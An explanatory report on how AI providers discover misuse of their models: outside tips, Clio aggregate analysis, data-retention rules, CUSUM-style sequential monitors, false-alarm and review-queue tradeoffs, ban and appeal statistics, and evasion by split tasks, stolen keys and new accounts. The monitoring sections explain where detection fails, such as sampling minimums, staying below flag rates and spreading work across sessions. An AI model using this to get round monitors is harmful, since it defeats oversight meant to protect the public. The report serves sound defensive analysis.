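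The user brought drafts and talking points and asked Claude to make them sound spontaneous. The user also advertised retail brands with the same template, so a reviewer who saw only a few conversations could easily have taken the whole account for a marketing business. Anthropic rated the operation one, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale, because it never spread beyond a group of fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform.

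The two tips Anthropic received led to the operation that had spread furthest and the one that had spread least. Two cases can't establish a rule, but this is the difference we would expect if researchers find operations after the content is published and AI companies find them while it is still being drafted. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI could recognise the returning users only because it had caught them before, so its tip may have shortened the lag on Claude but did not shorten the original lag on ChatGPT.

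Social media companies and AI companies share information with each other. In one case, OpenAI banned accounts that were translating messages for a romance scam and passed its findings to other companies. Meta then traced the activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia. In the fake-jobs case, OpenAI received the lead from Meta.

A tip to a provider can also lead it to information that helps outsiders. After the unnamed partner told OpenAI about the suspected North Korean hackers, OpenAI found them debugging code that contained the web addresses of malware. Security companies appeared not to know these addresses. OpenAI submitted them to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the malware.

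A published report can also help providers identify an actor, but more slowly than sharing identifiers directly. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection from Anthropic's public report. If OpenAI had been able to give Anthropic usable identifiers in 2024, Anthropic might have found the actor sooner. Neither company says whether OpenAI tried to share any.

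### Crimes that outsiders made public first

Outsiders sometimes report misuse publicly before the provider does. In August 2026, Fortune cited a Reuters report about Russian-speaking criminals who had used the AI coding assistant Cursor and had hacked a Belgian chemical company and six other companies that year. The report was based on data from the company Gambit Security. Fortune doesn't say whether Cursor's owner, SpaceX, already knew.

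That case is unusual because the outsiders identified the AI tool. More often they describe the crime, and the provider later reveals that AI played a part. The FBI warned in August 2025 about fake lawyers who offered to recover money for fraud victims and then charged them fees. Six months later, OpenAI disclosed that a group behind this scam had used ChatGPT, mostly to translate messages to and from its targets. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers had taken over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. In September, Anthropic attributed the same method to a Russian espionage group that had used Claude. The group's AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product began to detect it.

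Whoever publishes a case first may not have discovered it first, since providers often wait months before they disclose a case. In two hacking cases from October 2025, it is especially hard to tell who discovered the misuse first. One group of Korean-speaking ChatGPT users resembled hackers whom the security company Trellix had described attacking South Korean diplomatic missions. A Chinese-speaking group overlapped with hackers whom two other security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, were tracking. At least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. OpenAI's report leaves open whether the company found the account by searching its records for that address or found the account first and noticed the match later.

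Outsiders' discoveries of AI misuse also reach the provider less directly than discoveries of network break-ins or workplace fraud reach the affected company. A company that suffers a break-in or employs a thief is the victim, and it can act on what its own staff notice. When a fraud ring uses ChatGPT, the victims have no connection to OpenAI and seldom know which model wrote the messages. They are more likely to complain to a bank, a dating app or the police, and OpenAI learns of the fraud only if one of these passes the complaint on. The share of break-ins or thefts that outsiders report would therefore be a poor guide to the share of AI misuse they report.

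Stolen access keys are a partial exception, because the provider's customer is then a victim and may notice the extra use. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European parties ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the owners reported the misuse.

### Do providers give themselves too much credit?

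Providers have an obvious interest in showing that their own systems work, and their wording can give that impression even when an outsider supplied the first lead. "Internal investigation" describes who did the work, not where the first lead came from. Anthropic uses the phrase for the Kenyan case, for example, although it acknowledges that OpenAI tipped it off. Its five other investigations could also have begun with an outside lead, such as a news story or a call from another company. Only the two "internal detections" clearly began without one, so outsiders may have supplied the first lead in as few as two of the nine cases or as many as seven. Anthropic's statement that it "detected" the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 is equally unclear about where the first lead came from.

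Some of what the companies publish is evidence against deliberate bias. Anthropic gave credit to OpenAI, a direct competitor, and OpenAI credited Meta with three of its cases. Anthropic also admits to failures that a company trying to exaggerate its systems' performance would probably have left out. In one of its Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

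However, these are the easiest tips to acknowledge. Thanking Meta or OpenAI does a provider little harm and encourages them to send more. All Eyes on Wagner had published its own investigation of the radio station, and could have objected if Anthropic had claimed the discovery for itself. Admitting that a victim had complained weeks earlier, or that the police had called first, would be more embarrassing. None of the six tips came from a victim, a customer or the police.

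The closest thing to a victim's report is in a case from June 2025. Scammers, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write a text message offering high pay for trivial online tasks, and sent it to apparently random British phone numbers. One belonged to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI named the case "Wrong Number" after that message, but doesn't say whether the message started the investigation or reached someone already working on it.

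## How does privacy-preserving analysis find misuse, and what delay does it add?

No provider has enough staff to read every conversation, and most users would object if one did. In privacy-preserving aggregate analysis, an AI model reads the conversations and staff see a summary of what groups of users are doing. Finding misuse this way takes time because the misuse has to leave enough conversations in the records, the provider has to run the analysis, and a person has to check the result.

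The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024 in the post Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### How Clio turns conversations into groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the paper behind the system, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. For a study of general use, Anthropic sampled one million from eight days in October 2024.
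2. It records several features of each conversation. A simple program can count the messages, while a small Claude model answers questions such as what task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details.
3. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together. Two requests can land in the same group without sharing any words.
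4. A larger Claude model reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
6. It arranges the groups into broader categories on a map that analysts can explore.

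Anthropic changes this procedure when it looks for misuse. These safety runs skip step 5, which would hide some of the people Anthropic wants to find, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Unlike the research version, safety runs also cover some traffic from the API, the channel through which other companies' software uses Claude.

The published privacy figures therefore apply to the research version. Tamkin and colleagues found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of raw conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries from step 2, and in none of the final group descriptions. Anthropic tells users that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, but a safety run may lead to such an analysis. The privacy of a safety run depends more on who may see the results.

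### What the tests measured and what Clio found

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The test material probably caused part of the drop, because Claude tends to be evasive when asked to write harmful conversations. Staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Their main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations, though they usually kept the more harmful ones.

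These are good results for a sorting task, but they don't measure what share of misuse Clio finds. The harmful test set had about a thousand conversations per topic, while a real scheme may account for only a few in a sample. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

The misuse Clio found was large-scale and repetitive. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were automated and working together, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts that used an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play, and to others that resold access to Claude without permission. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how long any of these accounts had been active, so the detection delay can't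 be calculated from these cases.

Clio can also show where classifiers fail. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags on a sample of 500,000 conversations with Claude's separate ratings of how concerning each conversation was. Averaged within each group of conversations, the two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Misuse that classifiers often miss could continue for a long time before anyone made this kind of comparison.

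### Where the time goes

If a provider ran the analysis every week, a scheme that began on a random day would continue for three and a half days on average before the next run. Tamkin and colleagues give no schedule for Anthropic's safety runs. Their research samples covered between one and three weeks, so the oldest conversations in the longest sample were about three weeks old before the analysis could finish.

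Anthropic can shorten this wait when it knows a risky period is coming. It ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a Claude model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US general election. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Sampling only a small share of traffic and setting a minimum group size can lengthen the delay or hide a scheme permanently. Suppose a provider samples 1% of its conversations each week and shows analysts only groups with at least 100 sampled conversations. A scheme needs about 10,000 conversations a week to reach that minimum. A scheme with 500 a week contributes about five to the sample, and it stays hidden however long it runs because the count restarts each week.

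Because the sampling is random, the cut-off is not exact. A scheme with 8,000 conversations a week has about a 2% chance of appearing in any given week. The chance rises to about 50% at 10,000 conversations and about 97% at 12,000. A scheme that starts at 500 a week and doubles every month would take a little over four months to reach 10,000. The minimum therefore delays the discovery of a growing scheme and prevents the discovery of one that stays small.

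The provider could combine samples from successive weeks. The scheme with 500 conversations a week would then reach 100 sampled conversations after 20 weeks, but only if the provider kept the conversations or their summaries that long. If it kept records for 30 days, it would never have more than about 21 of the scheme's conversations to group.

A larger sample would also help. If the provider sampled a fifth of all traffic, the same scheme would reach the minimum in its first week. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs only $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, but they assumed an average of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation. According to Sumers and colleagues, a single exchange in which Claude operates a computer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Summarising an exchange that long would cost at least a hundred times as much as summarising a 1,000-token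 conversation.

The 100-conversation minimum in this example applies only to a system like Clio's research version. In a safety run, staff could see a group of five conversations. But Clio handles rare topics poorly, and five unusual conversations may end up inside a larger, harmless group. They also have to be in the sample. If a scheme consists of ten conversations, 1% sampling has a 90% chance of missing them all.

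Human follow-up adds more time. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's groups, so designated staff have to review any suspicious group and investigate the accounts. In the election runs, they often ran Clio again before deciding whether to remove anyone. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how long this work took.

Analysts spend some of that time on false leads. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to Claude slightly favour descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly. If an analyst's question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong.

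### Analysing one account at a time

Clio looks across many users, so it is better at finding a network of accounts than a single customer who spreads misuse out over time. Hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers and colleagues published in February 2025, covers part of this gap. A model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens, so hundreds of summaries fit into a single request. The model then reports on the overall pattern, usually for one user, rating the potential harm and citing typical exchanges. If a reviewer agrees that the report indicates a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random selection of others.

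Staff rated 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. The reports on whole users were harder to grade, but in practice staff found them highly reliable. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This suggests that there was little serious misuse of the computer-use feature in its first months, but it also means there were few chances to test how quickly the method would catch something worse.

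This method lets staff notice a user's activity even when it resembles no one else's. The delay lasts until enough exchanges have accumulated, the model has written its report and a reviewer has read it. A report on one account can still miss a scheme that runs across many accounts.

In 2026, Anthropic also let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design Clio studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Some of the resulting groups of conversations described violations, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity, and Anthropic routinely passes such findings to its safety staff. The conversations dated from April and May, and Anthropic published the first results in August. It described the pilot as slow by the standards of an AI lab. A study like this can reveal an unfamiliar kind of misuse, but it is poorly suited to stopping a particular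 scheme because the safety staff receive only aggregated data.

### Searching old conversations again

Staff have reason to search stored exchanges again when they get a new classifier or a new clue, such as an email address from an outside tip. If the provider keeps exchanges only briefly, the search can miss a whole scheme, not just its beginning. For example, if the provider keeps exchanges for 30 days and a clue arrives on 1 September, staff could still find an active scheme but would miss one that ended in July.

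The clearest published example is Anthropic's 30-day sweep for research linked to adversarial state institutions. Anthropic found roughly 35 efforts, some with notable dual-use potential, meaning the same knowledge could serve medicine or weapons. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. Anthropic apparently searched by who the users were, which can turn up work that no classifier flagged.

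Estimating how many such efforts begin each year requires knowing how long they last, because a 30-day sweep can catch any effort that overlaps those 30 days. If efforts began at a steady rate, finding 35 in one sweep would imply about 32 new ones a year if each lasted a year, or about 345 if each lasted a week. With week-long efforts, a single sweep would miss nine-tenths of the year's total.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it searched 30 days, but 30 days is also a common limit on how long providers keep business customers' data.

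### How long the records last

The rules depend on the product and on whether an automatic safety system has marked the exchange as a likely violation ("flagged content" in the table).

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content and other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for consumers | Five years if the user allows training on it, otherwise 30 days | Up to two years, and safety scores up to seven years |
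| Claude business products with saved chats | Until the customer deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to two years, and safety scores up to seven years |
| Anthropic's strongest models (Fable and Mythos) | At least 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation or if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days in logs for monitoring abuse | Longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm |
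| Zero data retention with OpenAI | Not kept | Images that may show child sexual abuse |

Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to consumers and business customers. In retrospective detection, a new classifier is useful mainly for exchanges that older ones failed to flag. Anthropic may delete those exchanges soonest, so these exceptions help least with them. Anthropic keeps the scores for longer than the text, but if a classifier missed the misuse, its low score is little help without the text.

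Thirty days is also short compared with the known cases. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude for a month, and the Chinese hacker who attacked Vietnamese targets used it for nine months. Anthropic could tell how long the Vietnam campaign lasted, so it must have had some evidence that went back much further than 30 days.

With zero data retention, the provider has no stored exchanges to group or search. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but OpenAI's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A scheme of harmless-looking requests could continue until the customer noticed it or an outsider sent a tip. Even with a good tip, the provider couldn't recover what the users had already asked.

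OpenAI approves customers individually for zero data retention on its API and makes them responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. This is reasonable for a bank that supervises its own employees, but it fails when the customer is involved in the misuse, as with the platform that used a zero-retention service to hide life scientists' requests to Claude. OpenAI can start keeping a customer's flagged exchanges to investigate severe risks, but it has to notify the customer first, and it can't recover exchanges it has already discarded.

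### The dispute over longer storage

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it would keep all prompts to and outputs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreaking, for example, a user rewords a request, hundreds of times if necessary, until a version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic said its classifiers also need to consider many requests together to detect espionage and extortion campaigns.

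Many business customers have legal or contractual duties that make it hard to let a supplier store their data. InfoQ (2026) reported that companies using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, some of which had chosen it because of where their data stayed, wanted to know whether the rule was a one-time exception or the new standard. Anthropic had signalled that it was the new standard.

Privacy matters for reasons beyond these companies' duties. If a tenth of raw conversations can identify someone, 30 days of them would be valuable to a thief or to a government that wanted to know what its critics had asked. Civil society experts Anthropic consulted about Clio raised the question of government access. Wider scanning has risks even if no person reads the text. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that tools like Clio could be used to interfere with civil liberties, that users might find them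 invasive, and that innocent people could lose their accounts if a provider acted on the groups automatically.

Anthropic replies that it limits who can see the data and for how long. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can under controlled conditions, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. After 30 days the system deletes everything except flagged material and whatever the law requires Anthropic to keep. These rules don't help a company that isn't allowed to let outsiders store its data at all.

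Anthropic also cites an outside audit for Clio's research version. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups in the 2026 studies. They identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that layers of protection without a formal guarantee can still leak private details, and disputes that the audit rules this out. It names URANIA as a system that offers a formal guarantee.

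Stronger privacy would make the research version less useful for finding misuse. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group for future studies. In the assumed example, raising the minimum from 100 sampled conversations to 500 would mean a scheme needed about 50,000 conversations a week to appear. A formal privacy guarantee typically ensures that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. That suits a study of how people use AI, but it means the results can't be used to find one person who is misusing it.

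### Monitoring records that the customer keeps

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to remove the need for providers to store data for longer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, OpenAI's staff receive an alert that gives the type and severity of the activity, but not the text of the conversations.

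Anthropic relaxed its own rule for some customers soon afterwards. Under its *Covered Models*, updated to include Fable 5.2, the default retention period is still 30 days, but eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications for a limited time. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called the change a reversal after pressure from business customers, though it is narrower than that headline suggests. Anthropic intends to move the eligible customers to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. This system combines automatic monitoring with the option of keeping the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

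Both designs could produce a first alert sooner, because software can again compare one request with another. But it may become harder to get from an alert to discovering misuse. Under OpenAI's system, the customer can read the flagged conversations and decide whether to share them. An honest company might recognise an employee's fraud sooner than OpenAI could, since it knows what the employee is supposed to be doing. But if the company itself is misusing the model, it has little reason to share anything, and OpenAI has to decide whether to ban it without seeing its requests.

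## Why does faster detection bring more false alarms?

Ordinary customers also set off automatic flags, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. A provider that banned every account at its first flag would act fast but usually be wrong. Waiting for more flags reduces mistakes but lets misuse continue. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, originally for quality control in factories, and have worked out roughly how many extra false alarms come with faster detection.

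### Adding up weak evidence

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule now called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". A provider that applied it to AI misuse would keep a running score for each account. Exchanges that look more like misuse than ordinary use raise the score, and the rest lower it. The score can't fall below zero, so months of innocent use can't offset later misuse. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

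Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an ordinary customer's exchanges and 10% of a misuser's (all numbers in this example are invented). A flag is ten times as likely for the misuser, so CUSUM adds the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, to a customer's score for each flag. An unflagged exchange is slightly more likely for the ordinary customer (99% against 90%), so CUSUM subtracts about 0.1 for each one. About 24 unflagged exchanges cancel one flag. The ordinary customer averages only one flag per 100 exchanges, so their score keeps falling back to zero, while the misuser's rises by about 14 points per 100 exchanges.

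A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and real ones later. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how much later. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains, he measured false alarms by the average run between them when nothing is wrong, and delay by its average in the worst case. He showed that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule when false alarms are rare. The delay is then roughly

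expected delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of exchanges between false alarms on an innocent account. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average exchange by the misuser provides. In the example,

I = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144.

If the provider accepts one false alarm per million exchanges, ln(γ) is 13.8 and the expected delay is about 96 exchanges. If the misuser is more careful and the classifier flags only 2% of their exchanges, I falls to 0.0039 and the delay rises to about 3,500 exchanges. At 100 exchanges a day, that is five weeks instead of one day. The delay grows 37-fold when the flag rate falls to a fifth, because the delay depends on how far the misuser stands out from everyone else.

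The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and here it overestimates the delay. A more accurate approximation gives about 70 exchanges (less than a day) and 1,800 exchanges (two and a half weeks), which is still a large difference.

### A rare error across millions of accounts

A provider with ten million customers who each make ten exchanges a day handles 100 million exchanges daily. At one false alarm per million exchanges, it would get about 100 false alarms a day, even though each customer would set one off only about once every 270 years. The table uses Lorden's formula to show the effect of changing the threshold.

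| Exchanges between false alarms on one account | False alarms a day across all accounts | Delay if 10% of the misuser's exchanges are flagged | Delay if 2% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 48 exchanges | 1,800 exchanges |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 64 | 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 1 million | 100 | 96 | 3,500 |
| 10 million | 10 | 112 | 4,100 |

Halving the delay in detecting the careless misuser, from 96 exchanges to 48, multiplies false alarms by a thousand. Cutting false alarms from 100 a day to 10 delays detection of the careless misuser by only 16 exchanges, or about four hours, but delays detection of the careful one by nearly 600, or six days.

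A better classifier can shorten the delay without adding false alarms. If it flagged 20% of the careless misuser's exchanges instead of 10%, and still only 1% of everyone else's, the delay would fall from 96 exchanges to 32.

The number of false alarms depends on the number of ordinary customers, while the number of correct alarms depends on the number of misusers. If 20 misusers reach the threshold on a day with 100 false alarms, one alarm in six is correct. At the fastest setting in the table, about one in 5,000 would be correct.

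### How alarms turn into a queue

A false alarm needn't lead to a ban if someone checks it. But checking takes time, and the wait for a reviewer adds to the detection lag.

Suppose the review team can check 130 alarms a day. With 100 false alarms and 20 real ones a day, it keeps up, and each alarm waits a few hours. The provider then lowers the threshold to catch careful misusers sooner, accepting a false alarm every 500,000 exchanges instead of every million. By the formula, the alarm for a careful misuser comes 177 exchanges earlier, which saves less than two days. But false alarms double to 200 a day, and the team falls behind by 90 alarms a day. After a month, the queue holds 2,700 alarms and a new one waits three weeks, so discovery takes about 19 days longer than it did before the change.

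The threshold therefore has to suit both the number of reviewers and the quality of the classifier. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) accordingly look for the monitor that catches the most misuse within a fixed limit on false alarms. The provider can also have reviewers check the most serious alarms first, although the others then wait longer, or have a second model check alarms before a person does. According to Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, developers often pair a classifier that needs little compute with a slower, more accurate one in this way.

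### Where the model fails

The worked example assumes that exchanges are independent, but real ones often come in related runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for analysing whole interactions for this reason, instead of isolated pairs of prompt and response. A novelist working on a poisoning scene might collect seven flags in an afternoon, enough to set off the alarm in the example. If many customers work like this, false alarms will be far more frequent than one per million exchanges. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the delay formula still holds for dependent exchanges if the average evidence per exchange settles to a constant, but this may not happen when a person moves from one project to another.

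The provider also has to tune CUSUM to the flag rate it expects from a misuser. The version tuned to a 10% flag rate adds 2.3 for a flag and subtracts 0.1 otherwise, so the score rises on average only when the flag rate is above about 4%. A careful misuser's score, at a flag rate of 2%, would keep falling back to zero like an innocent customer's, and only a chance cluster of flags would set off the alarm. The delay of 3,500 exchanges assumes that the provider has tuned the rule to a 2% rate. The provider could run several versions at once, but each would add false alarms.

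Misusers can deliberately stay below such a limit, for instance by mixing in harmless requests or rewording harmful ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports tests in which 42.1% of 6,000 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak, but a CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in only 13.8%.

### Tests of monitors that accumulate evidence

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposed that providers store each user's past queries and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. This relies on a stable account or other identifier. Researchers have since built and tested several monitors that accumulate evidence over a conversation, an account or a group of accounts.

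*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on about 30,000 conversations in which an attacker gradually persuades a model to give a harmful answer, along with harmless conversations on the same topics. The monitor scores the risk at each turn and adds up the scores. On average, it gave a warning 1.11 turns before the model complied, and it raised false alarms in 7.9% of the harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, the warning came 1.49 turns ahead, but the false alarm rate rose to 13.8%. The conversations had only about five turns each, so this doesn't show how CUSUM would perform over weeks.

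Two other sets of tests also show that greater speed or coverage brings more errors. The monitor from Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI reads a model's internal activity at each token and keeps a memory of earlier tokens. One of their tests used single requests about hacking. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine suspicious groups. They hid simulated attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations.

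| Test | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, gradual jailbreaks | 7.9% false alarms, warning 1.11 turns ahead | 13.8% false alarms, warning 1.49 turns ahead |
| Alfano and colleagues, single hacking requests | 2.0% false alarms, 67.6% of misuse caught | 5.7% false alarms, 78.7% caught |
| Brown and colleagues, attacks across accounts | 1.5% false alarms, 65.8% of attacks caught | 4.3% false alarms, 85.0% caught |

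Accumulating evidence across conversations can ease the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms. In Brown and colleagues' test, an ordinary monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught only 55% of the attacks at the stricter setting. To catch 85%, it had to refuse 9% of harmless conversations. Their monitor, which accumulated evidence, also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Its advantage was larger when there was only ten times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, but a real provider has far more than 100 times as much.

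Using 336 test cases, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared judging each session separately with keeping a list of what each user has obtained across sessions, such as a fake login page in one and code for sending emails in another. Judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of the misuse, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Keeping a list caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. The published rates imply that half the cases were misuse and that false flags among the 168 harmless cases doubled from three to six, even though the share of correct flags barely changed. If only one user in a thousand were a misuser, the same error rates would make about 98% of the flags wrong.

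False alarm rates also depend on which harmless sessions the researchers test. Alfano and colleagues' monitor caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long sessions while flagging 5.44% of the harmless sessions, some of which were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the same setting flagged 0.56%. Even at that rate, a provider with ten million sessions a day would flag 56,000 of them. Longer sessions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so a rate measured on short sessions will be too low for customers who leave an agent running all day.

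A simple alarm can be faster than a more elaborate statistical method. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared sequential tests, which weigh the whole series of safety scores, with an alarm that goes off as soon as one score crosses a calibrated threshold. The simple alarm consistently went off earlier. One of the sequential tests caught the most on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple alarm caught the most on another set. The quality of the scores mattered more than the method. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly everything, but with a general-purpose one they caught less than 80%.

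An alarm can also be too early to be useful. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful transcript from the model's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the transcripts in which a user had split up a harmful task. But the first flag fell inside the marked stretch in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A reviewer might find nothing wrong yet and dismiss such an alarm, and the provider would lose its early warning.

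A monitor's memory of earlier suspicious examples can also cause false alarms. During two months of trial attacks on the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and raised the false alarm rate. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious examples.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many of their owners appeal and how many appeals succeed, but not how many alerts its systems produce. So outsiders can't calculate what share of alerts are false or how long its review queue is.

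Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of that year and, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The table compares three half-years with available appeal results. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the campaign No AI Lockout has reproduced the appeal figures for late 2025.

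| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled as the number of bans rose almost eightfold. This could be because Anthropic started to ban on weaker evidence, or because it became more generous in reviewing appeals. Many of the bans may also have nothing to do with harmful use, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as one of the grounds for a ban.

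Appeals are a poor measure of wrongful bans, because 96.5% of the banned accounts in the latest period brought no appeal. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the figure would be 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.4%, since an innocent customer who has lost months of work has a much stronger reason to appeal than someone who runs thousands of fake accounts.

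OpenAI's figures for the European Union are also hard to turn into an error rate. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts each action separately when it takes several actions on one piece of content, and it includes warnings in the suspensions category. It also reports its median time to act on notices from outsiders, but this excludes any delay before the notice arrived.

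Mistakes can also hit many customers at once, which a per-account false alarm rate doesn't predict. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, describes a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026. OpenAI had reported the affected accounts as resolved, but according to the reply, anyone still locked out would probably need an individual review.

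## How do hidden identities, split tasks and new accounts lengthen the delay?

A monitor can add up evidence from several exchanges only if those exchanges can be linked. People who misuse AI often make them hard to link. They divide a project into harmless-looking pieces, use a real customer's stolen credentials, or open new accounts after a ban. Some use a reseller relay, a service that passes many people's requests to a model through accounts that hide those people's identities. The provider may already hold enough evidence to recognise the misuse, but it is scattered across sessions and accounts that nobody has connected.

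### Work divided into harmless pieces

Splitting a task hides its purpose. Every request is still in the provider's records, but no single one shows what the work is for.

The group in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket (GTG-87001) had two other missile programmes, one of them for a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Dividing work like this isn't suspicious in itself, since ordinary software teams do it too. But Anthropic found that the group also concealed what the software was for, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

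Anthropic's investigators found the group while looking for weapons development. They give no date for its first request or for the discovery, so the detection lag is unknown. The lag was long enough for the group to hold a field test and build a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

In the Russian procurement case (GTG-27006), a manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for German magnetic sensors, wafers for space-grade solar cells and oxygen systems for aircrew, among other things. The manager's emails hid who the final customer was, and a request for a quote looks much the same whether that customer is a hospital or an arms maker. In briefings to a director, however, the manager openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls, according to Anthropic.

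In a case like this, the delay may depend on when the user first writes down the purpose and how soon someone at the provider connects that document to the user's other activity. Anthropic doesn't say whether the briefings led to the discovery.

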